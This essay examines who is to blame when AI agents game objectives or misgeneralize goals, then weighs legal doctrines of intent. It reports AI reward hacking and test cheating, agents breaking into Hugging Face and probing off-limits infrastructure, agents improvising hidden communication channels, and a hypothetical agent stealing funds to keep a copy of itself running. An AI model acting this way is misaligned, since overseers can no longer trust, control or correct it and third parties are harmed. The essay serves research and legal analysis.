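The rate also depends on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. In tests of hacking skill by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tried to cheat some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read the transcripts may have missed cases.

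Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the harshest warning, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. In four models, though, a warning increased cheating.

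Agents are also influenced by what their teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work and knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted. While the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

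All these figures depend on someone's judgement of what counts as cheating, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. To address this, Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can check afterwards whether they were used. Rates from everyday use are even harder to establish. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

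### Is it the designer's fault?

The argument that gaming is the designer's fault has three premises:

1. The designer wrote the objective.
2. The system pursued the objective as written.
3. If a system pursues its objective as written and the result is bad, the error is in the objective.

So the bad result is the designer's error.

Ward (2026) states the second premise in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*: "Nothing malfunctioned." He is writing about an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, and in 88% of its runs it hacked the environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The US standards agency NIST says that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking, which supports the step from the objective to its author.

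The 2016 boat fits the argument very well, because its developers chose the score that was its only measure of success. Even so, their error is a fault only if they were careless about something they could have foreseen, and the boat hurt nobody by going in circles. Three other objections matter more when the harm is serious.

**Nobody can write a complete specification.** Skalse and colleagues' theorem is a precise version of this complaint, and *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 Anthropic post, concedes that the industry has no general solution. If no designer could have written a safe objective, it seems harsh to call an unsafe one an error.

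The theorem, however, rules out only a simplified reward that never puts any two policies in the wrong order. It allows a reward whose highest-scoring policy is the right one, and Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a reward always exists in principle. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent whose permissions leave it only a few options. A designer who can't write a perfect objective can still restrict the agent, test it before release and stop relying on the score alone.

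Imperfect objectives alone don't seem to explain gaming, because models of similar ability should then game about equally often. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods make a substantial difference. Even if nobody can write a complete objective, that excuses a designer only for failing to reach zero. It is a poor excuse for a rate of 62.8% when others have got below 1%. The designer's error is relying on an objective they knew to be incomplete, which they could have avoided.

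**Models sometimes know that the shortcut is unwanted.** AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raising concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out. This is a problem for the second premise, because AISI's tasks came with rules, and a model that breaks a rule it has read is not pursuing the objective as written. The rule "do not search the internet for the flag" contains no drafting error that would explain why a model searched anyway.

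It is not always clear that AISI's models knew they were cheating. They often wrote nothing about cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. But in some cases the models clearly did know, which is all the objection requires.

A defender of the argument can reply that the training objective is the one that matters. If the developer's scoring rewarded success however the model achieved it, the model may have learned to treat written rules as optional. That is plausible, but it moves the blame from whoever wrote the instructions to the developer. It also leaves open whether the system is pursuing any objective that somebody wrote. For example, the attack on Hugging Face could not have earned OpenAI's agents any points. A system can also learn a goal that merely fitted its training,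 but that is a different failure, called goal misgeneralization.

If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system can't bear moral responsibility, the model isn't to blame. But its apparent knowledge does clear the person who wrote a sound instruction. An employee who read the same rule and broke it would take much of the blame. When an agent breaks it, either nobody takes that share or it goes to the people who trained the agent or chose to use it.

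**The objective's author and the deployer may be different parties.** The argument refers to a single "designer", but in the invoice case the developer wrote the rewards that shaped the model, and the finance manager wrote "clear all overdue accounts by Friday". Taken literally, the argument implies that the finance manager is to blame for writing the objective the agent was working on. That seems wrong if the same instruction would have been harmless with another model.

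Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have evidence on how much each party contributes. One of their eight settings is close to the invoice case. A model records sales on the last day of the quarter, and its emails include chances to log invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. The genuine sales fall short of the quota the deployer set, so a model that reaches the quota has gamed it. The researchers ran four pairs of openly available models through all eight settings. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% relative to the first. Both models had the same instructions, so the increase came from the developer's side.

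Deployers can also change how often a system cheats. Kouremetis cut cheating by about three-quarters by improving the prompt alone. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more after seeing an accepted cheat, and deployers normally decide whether agents can see one another's work.

These experiments suggest a way to divide blame in individual cases. Suppose the invoice agent marks fourteen accounts as closed without paying them. Investigators could give the same instruction to other models, and give the same model a more careful instruction. If most models falsify the ledger when told that only closed accounts count, the firm's wording is the better explanation, but if only this model does, the developer's training is. Often either a different model or a more careful instruction would have prevented the harm, so both parties contributed. The firm can't then blame the developer alone, because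 it also chose the model, and models differ widely in how often they cheat on the same tasks.

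## Goal misgeneralization and whether it changes who is to blame

The case for blaming the designer depends on finding an error in the objective, but a system can pursue a goal nobody wanted even when the objective is correct. In goal misgeneralization, a developer rewards the right behaviour and the system learns to earn the reward, but its behaviour in a new situation shows that it learned a different goal that fitted the training equally well. The developer can then say that the specification was right. How much this excuses the developer depends on what else they controlled.

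### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reported the first experiments on this failure. It says an agent misgeneralizes its goal when, in conditions unlike its training, it keeps its skill but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something else. The paper calls the developer's reward, $R$, the intended objective, and the reward the agent seems to follow, $R'$, the behavioural objective. During training, the two are correlated closely enough that pursuing $R'$ also earns plenty of $R$.

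The agent has to keep its skill, because an agent that simply stops coping has a different problem. To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system takes. One treats the system as an agent heading for some goal, and the other treats it as a device following a fixed rule. If the reward is low but on average

$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$,

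so that the path is more probable on the agent explanation, the system has misgeneralized its goal. They tried this on simulated paths across a grid. When the paths led reliably to the square where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. When the paths mostly wandered at random, it gave 0.067.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. In one of its examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order while an expert bot showed it the way. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it. The agent kept collecting penalties, which it could observe, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.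 When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, but this was less damaging than competently following the wrong bot.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

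The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to move right.

The agent might instead have learned to head for the wall, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Training also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how well the agent is doing. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions touching the wall, so one correct reward had produced two wrong goals in the same system, moving right and reaching the wall.

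Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing it in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. A training run took about 30 hours on one V100 graphics processor, and moving the coin in 2,000 of the 100,000 levels would add almost no time. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

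A little variety doesn't always work so well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### A test that separates the two failures

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming in a footnote. A system that games its specification scores highly on the reward function, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. Any bad behaviour can therefore be checked by whether it would have scored highly on the stated objective. The racing boat's circles were specification gaming because they earned points, whereas running past the coin earned nothing and was misgeneralization.

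Shah and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they train the system with, and the one that best describes its behaviour. Gaming occurs when the training objective differs from what the designers want. In misgeneralization, the system behaves as if it had a different objective from the one used in training.

Suppose the invoice agent's developer replaces the flawed ledger score with the true reward, which is the number of suppliers paid minus the number of employees left without wages. The bank balance is $400,000 in every training week, enough to cover all 24 overdue bills and the $105,000 payroll. Two different goals then earn the same reward, and they earn different rewards only when the balance falls to $180,000.

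| What the agent has learned to do | Reward in a training week | Reward in the short week |
|---|---|---|
| Pay as many bills as the payroll allows | 24 | 10 |
| Pay every overdue bill | 24 | −36 |

An agent that has learned to pay every overdue bill has a perfect training record, but in the short week it pays all 24 bills and sixty people go without wages. The correct reward scores this at −36, so an agent trained on that reward has misgeneralized its goal. If it had been trained on the old ledger score, the same payments would have earned full marks and the failure would have been gaming. The bank statements would be identical in both cases, so an investigator needs the developer's records of what training rewarded to tell which failure occurred.

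The test also requires us to name an objective. The finance manager told the agent to clear all overdue accounts by Friday, and paying all 24 does that, whether or not training would have rewarded it. To explain how the agent acquired its goal, we should use the training reward as the objective, because the instruction came only after training had shaped the agent.

The server bills case, where the agent buys server time so that a copy of it can keep running, is different because the ledger score's particular mistake would not explain the agent's goal. Those payments close no overdue accounts, so they would earn nothing directly even under that score. An agent might learn the goal of staying switched on because doing so had always gone along with finishing the work.

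The test can be hard to apply even with inside knowledge. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected misgeneralization, because the model had probably seen few harmful questions in training, and the goal of giving an informative answer would have fitted the rest of the training data. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the objective was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

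### What training had rewarded in OpenAI's models

The test has to be applied twice to the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, once to their training and once to ExploitGym. OpenAI describes two cases from training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a way to write files to where the original was stored, got access to the original and copied it into its answer. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site's interface didn't let it set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time.

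Training rewarded both agents, so both were gaming under the test. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the attack. The models had also probed off-limits infrastructure more often as at least one of those runs went on.

ExploitGym then gave the models many tasks on which honest work did not succeed. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks across many attempts. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some may be very hard rather than impossible, but either way the agents were mostly looking for help on tasks where the approved methods had failed.

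Whether the agents were still gaming the scorer depends on which part of their behaviour one considers. The scorer accepted any correct flag, so a stolen one would have scored highly, and OpenAI calls the attempt to steal solutions from Hugging Face reward hacking. But that description doesn't fit the whole attack. The agents were mainly trying to fool a check that the scorer never made, which could not raise their score. This is much closer to misgeneralization, because they were applying a goal that had been rewarded in training, roughly "get past the checker by whatever route works", where it was no longer rewarded and against written instructions.

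The case therefore involves gaming in training and misgeneralization afterwards. It is not a pure example of misgeneralization, because Langosco and colleagues' account assumes a correct reward. Here, training had mistakenly rewarded the goal that carried over, so OpenAI can't say that the specification was right.

The messages between agents developed in the opposite order. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that agents without the tool improvised channels because they had generalized from that training. Rewarding cooperation through the tool was sensible, so the habit probably began as misgeneralization. In rare cases, however, agents also used improvised channels during training, and training reinforced this, so from then on the reward was also at fault.

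### Models that aim at the grader's approval

A single learned goal can produce both failures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies "reward-seekers", models that work out what their grader rewards and act on that belief. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. The paper compares reward-seekers to the CoinRun agent because they pursue the grader's approval instead of what the developer wants, much as the agent moved right instead of pursuing the coin.

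A reward-seeker behaves well while the grader rewards the right things. If the grader has a flaw, the model exploits it, which is gaming. If nobody is grading, seeking approval no longer leads the model to do what its developers intended, and the result looks like misgeneralization. The test still classifies each incident, but it may classify two incidents differently even though the same goal caused both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also says that a flawed specification and poor generalization can occur together, and that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that rewards it, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

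To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

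| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after training that taught it to reward hack. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning to reward hack in training can therefore leave a model with a broader goal that it pursues in other settings.

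Work published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic supports this. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in the training. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning is less certain. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

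Researchers call what MacDiarmid and colleagues found "emergent misalignment". The term comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write insecure code without warning the user and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The term means broad misalignment that follows from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, so it covers much less than "emergent misbehaviour". The CoinRun agent isn't an example of emergent misalignment, because nothing the agent did in training was bad.

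Recent work on training dynamics suggests that gaming and misgeneralization can spread through the same mechanism. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a small simulation in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action, not on a particular trait. The trait still became more frequent during training when it was more common among good actions, and rarer when it was more common among bad ones. A habit of moving right could have spread this way in CoinRun, as could a habit of probing infrastructure in OpenAI's training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. If developers can measure those pressures during training, they will find it harder to say later that nobody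 could have known.

The remedy that worked in CoinRun may also fail against reward-seeking. Moving the coin takes reward away from an agent that only runs right. But a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks however varied the training is, so Højmark and colleagues warn that more variety may not remove the goal. *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a simplified mathematical model, even suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One plausible reason is that doing what the grader rewards succeeds in every environment, while a habit like running right succeeds in only a few.

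### Does a correct specification excuse more?

The argument for a greater excuse starts from the fact that the developer rewarded the right behaviour. If a driving instructor marks every lesson accurately but teaches only in daylight, and a pupil crashes on a first drive at night, the marking is not at fault. The CoinRun agent's reward was likewise accurate, since the agent received it if and only if it reached the coin.

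The developer also had less evidence of a problem. A system that games its reward during training leaves examples of bad behaviour in the records, but the CoinRun agent collected the coins and did nothing wrong until the coin moved. However, not every case of gaming shows up in training. An agent trained on the flawed ledger score would also look fine if the firm had plenty of money in every training week.

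No one could have worked out the learned goal from the reward, either. Shah and colleagues say their analysis shows only that training can produce either the intended goal or the misgeneralized one, and does not predict which. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) say the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments, which is why they studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It seems harsh to blame a developer for failing to predict a goal that specialists can't predict.

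The reply is that the developer chose the training situations and the tests as well as the reward, just as the instructor chose the hours of the lessons. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in these cases as underspecified, meaning that it is accurate but fits more than one goal. The situations in the training data determine which goals the feedback can rule out. On this view, the reward was right, but the training data left out part of what the developer wanted.

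This reply is strong when somebody could have seen the gap in advance. A developer can notice that two goals earn the same reward without predicting which one the agent will learn. Anyone who looked through the CoinRun levels could see that the coin never moved, and moving it in a few of them would have taken almost no work. The invoice agent's developer could likewise have expected that some firms have weeks when money is short. One trial run with a low balance would have revealed the problem, because the agent would have paid the eleventh invoice.

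Other gaps look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic comes, she wants video calls, but the system keeps steering her towards restaurants and misleads her about the risk. In every training set, countless features stay constant in this way, including the absence of a major war, and no developer can vary them all. The 2% figure also comes from a game in which the researchers already knew which feature to vary, so it is good evidence of how hard it is to fix a known gap but weak evidence of how hard it is to find one.

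Some precautions don't require anyone to guess the right feature. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all do well on the training data and asking a person whenever their outputs differ. In the short week, a model that pays every bill and a model that protects the payroll would choose differently on the eleventh invoice, so the finance manager would hear about it before the wages were gone. But a system that acts only when all the models agree may stop too often to be useful. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up to the original experiment, describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, without being told what earned a reward there. This method needs no new labels, but the agent still has to encounter the new situation before anyone relies on it.

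Deployers can share the blame, because they decide where to use a system. If the developer told the firm that the agent had only handled weeks with ample cash, the firm would bear much of the responsibility for using it unsupervised in a week when cash was short. The firm would have a better excuse if the developer didn't disclose this, though it would still know that it was short of cash.

A deployer can also supply the examples that lead a model to the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities whose values the model had to ask for. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The researchers had not retrained the model. In a case like this, the person who wrote the prompt chose the examples, and the developer may have had no chance to notice what they left out.

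A correct specification therefore gives a developer some excuse, but how much depends on whether anyone could have noticed that the training data or the prompt fitted two goals. The developer may be almost completely excused if it took a pandemic for the two goals to lead to different behaviour, but it has very little excuse if a low bank balance was enough, and perhaps less than it would have for an obscure flaw in a reward.

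OpenAI has a weaker excuse than the CoinRun developers or the maker of the restaurant agent, because the cheating was already in its own training records. In its defence, OpenAI says that developers sometimes want a model to find a hidden shortcut, so the boundary is hard to draw, and that at the scale of its training it struggles to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Both points are fair, but they describe known weaknesses. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learn to exploit loopholes in their training environments without being told to, so a developer that expects loopholes to remain has reason to look for models using them.

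After the attack, OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It now plans to set thresholds for intervening when misaligned behaviour appears during a training run. Such thresholds could have caught the agent that copied the software library, but they would not have caught the CoinRun agent, because it showed no sign of its wrong goal until the coin moved.

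## Intention, knowledge and foreseen side effects

Nobody in the invoice case wanted sixty employees to go without wages, but that result may still count as intended in law. Lawyers in several countries count some results as intended even though the defendant would rather have avoided them. The firm's responsibility therefore depends partly on how sure it was of what the agent would do with its power to make payments.

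### Purpose, knowledge and near certainty

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, has four levels of fault, which are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that uses child labour. The advocate would prefer not to hurt the night guard but is practically certain that the explosion will kill him. The advocate therefore kills the guard knowingly but not purposely. In the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely", so it doesn't cover this killing.

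English judges use the word "intention" more widely. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who died. The House of Lords held that a jury may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. English lawyers call this oblique intention, and it is roughly what the Code calls knowledge.

Germany and some other civil law countries define intention more broadly, to include *dolus eventualis*, in which a person sees a result as possible and accepts it. In a 1955 German case, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They thought of choking him unconscious with a leather strap, worried that this might kill him, and chose a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice treated the killing as intentional because the men had accepted that he might die as a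 result of the robbery, even though they didn't want him to.

Suppose leaving employees unpaid were a crime, and the firm couldn't cover both its overdue bills and Friday's payroll. If the finance manager told the agent to pay every overdue bill, the verdict would depend on what the manager was thinking.

| The finance manager | *Model Penal Code* | English law | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants the wages to fail | purpose | intention | intention |
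| doesn't want that, but is sure the agent will spend the payroll money | knowledge | jury may find intention | intention |
| thinks it may happen and accepts it | recklessness | recklessness | intention (*dolus eventualis*) |
| thinks it may happen but trusts the agent to keep enough back | recklessness, if the risk is bad enough | recklessness, if the risk is unreasonable | conscious negligence |
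| never thinks about the payroll | negligence at most | negligence at most | negligence at most |

The payment authority is the same in every row. Giving an agent the power to pay bills shows little more than that the firm meant it to pay bills. Showing that the firm intended a particular use of that power requires proof that a person at the firm foresaw or accepted it. In Borrowed password, the agent tricks a bookkeeper to get past the payment ceiling. The manager did not foresee anything like this, so the trick does not count as intended under any of the three countries' tests.

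Practical certainty is harder to apply to a deployer who runs thousands of tasks. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. A deployer who knows that figure isn't practically certain that the next run will involve cheating. But if every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one cheat in ten runs would be above 99.99%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one in a thousand runs would be 99.97%. On this reasoning, everyone who uses agents at scale knowingly causes some cheating, however careful they are.

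Carmakers are in the same position, since they know that some of their cars will kill people. In US tort law, being substantially certain of a harm can count as intending it. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends limiting this to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one place. A similar limit seems sensible for AI agents. A deployer who knows only that one run in a hundred will go wrong somewhere would not count as intending the harm, but a finance manager who can see that this week's payments will leave sixty named colleagues unpaid still could.

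### Double effect

Many moral philosophers deny that foreseeing a harm, even with certainty, amounts to intending it. The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from a passage in Aquinas on self-defence, permits a person to cause a foreseen harm if the act is not wrong in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. In the usual illustration, the doctrine may permit a bomber pilot to destroy a munitions factory knowing that civilians living nearby will die, but it never permits a pilot to kill the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's morale.

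In Overdue bills, where the agent stays within its permissions and empties the account, the missing wages don't help get the suppliers paid, so they are a side effect even if the manager was certain they would result. Under this doctrine, too, giving an agent a power doesn't mean intending everything it does with it. But the doctrine doesn't clear the manager, who fails the fourth condition because paying suppliers by Friday is hardly important enough to justify sixty people's missing wages.

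A serious objection to the doctrine of double effect is that people can describe what they intend very narrowly. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit. If they used a stick of dynamite to clear the exit, they might say they meant only to blow him to pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Nobody would accept this, but it is hard to say why the doctrine rules it out, since the explorers need an open exit and would be glad if he survived.

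The firm could similarly claim that it meant to pay 24 suppliers but not to empty the account, even though the 24 payments together amount to emptying it. Defenders of the doctrine reply that a harm close enough to what a person intends also counts as intended, but they haven't agreed on how close it has to be. The problem is worse with agents, because people usually give them only a goal. Somebody who tells an agent to "clear the accounts" hasn't specified any means, and can claim afterwards that whatever means the agent used wasn't part of the plan.

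### Setting a goal and not asking about the means

Suppose the firm's sales director tells an agent to get a rival's unpublished price list by Thursday and switches off the reports on how the agent works. The agent guesses the password of one of the rival's employees, logs in to the rival's server and copies the list.

If the director had told the agent to guess passwords, the agent's independence would not be a defence for the director. Under the innocent agent doctrine, a person who gets somebody blameless to carry out a crime is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. For example, a person who kills a patient by giving an unsuspecting nurse poisoned medicine to administer is guilty of murder. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, call an AI system the "quintessential" innocent agent, because it can act with great independence but can't have a guilty mind. The director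 would be guilty even if software is more like a burglar's crowbar than the human go-betweens the doctrine was made for, because a person who breaks in with a crowbar is guilty too.

If the director had said "use somebody's password if nothing else works", that would also count as purpose under the *Model Penal Code*, which expressly includes conditional purposes.

But the innocent agent doctrine only connects a person's existing intention to somebody else's act. It doesn't apply in Server transfer, where the agent steals money to keep a copy of itself running, because nobody at the firm meant anything to be stolen. In the price list case, the director can say the same about the password.

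Prosecutors can argue wilful blindness against a director who denies knowing a fact. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists knows it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had seen the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it, and the court upheld his conviction. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

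Switching off the reports looks like a deliberate step. Whether the director believed that the agent would probably break in depends on what had happened before. If the agent had guessed a password on its last job and the director turned the reports off the next morning, the case for wilful blindness is strong. If the director had never wondered how an agent gets an unpublished price list, that is carelessness, which wilful blindness doesn't cover.

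The Code's rule also covers only facts that already exist. On Monday, that included the agent's habit of guessing passwords but not Thursday's break-in, which was still in the future. For a future result, the Code requires a person to be aware that the result is practically certain. If the agent guesses passwords in six runs out of ten, even a director who knew everything about its habits wouldn't be practically certain that it would do so this time. The law can treat a wilfully blind director as having read the reports, but knowing what was in them might amount only to recklessness.

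Some lawyers would extend wilful blindness further. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest that courts may infer guilty knowledge when a company could have tested how an opaque system behaves under stress but declined to. Mukherjee and Chang would let claimants argue wilful blindness when a developer ignores warnings that its own system produced. The second suggestion seems sounder, at least where somebody knew the warnings existed and chose not to read them. A company that never ran a test was wilfully blind only if it was avoiding bad news, and it may instead have been trying to save money or time.

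When an independent customer commits a crime with the agent's help, the developer's knowledge may not be enough to show intent either. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* contrasts two US prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads site, edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and a jury convicted three of its officers. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives all its customers the same coding agent doesn't intend the crimes that a few of them commit with it, even if it knows some will do so.

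### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

These distinctions affect the outcome of a case only through the wording of the law that applies. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (*Title 18 § 1030* of the U.S. Code), has three clauses on damage to computers, and each requires a different state of mind.

| Clause | What the person must do | State of mind about the damage | Longest sentence for a first offence |
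|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | knowingly transmit a program, code or command | intention | usually 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | intentionally access a computer without authorization | recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | intentionally access a computer without authorization | none required | 1 year |

The longer sentences in the first two rows require one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 or damage to ten computers within a year. Clause (C) requires both damage and loss.

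In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit explained why the intent requirement applies to the access rather than the damage. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak computer security was. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, with four ways to break in, including guessing passwords. He didn't want to crash anything. The worm asked each machine whether it already had a copy, and normally left it alone if the answer was yes. But Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer, so he had the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often machines would be asked. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and cleaning up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

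Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The court disagreed, mainly because the wording of the offence had changed. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced this with a single "intentionally" before the access. According to a Senate report, Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, such as stumbling into somebody else's files. This concern was about the access rather than what happened afterwards. Congress has since rewritten the offence, but clauses (B) and (C) still apply "intentionally" to the access.

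Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think clause (B) could apply to a company whose agent broke in without being asked. In *AI Gone Rogue*, written after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, they say that disabling safeguards on a highly capable model, in an environment connected to outside networks, creates "a plausible theory of recklessness and liability". Their case for recklessness is plausible, but the clause has other elements.

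The defendant must be a person. The Act's definition includes companies, so OpenAI qualifies, but its agents don't. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an AI assistant that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon had told the assistant's maker, Perplexity, beforehand that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorized to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as the law firm Shumaker reports, and held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought the user had accessed them. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, and the court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility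 for AI agents, according to ZwillGen.

That reasoning helps a developer whose customers run the agent more than it helps OpenAI, which developed, deployed and used its agent itself. A prosecutor could therefore argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, using the agent as its tool.

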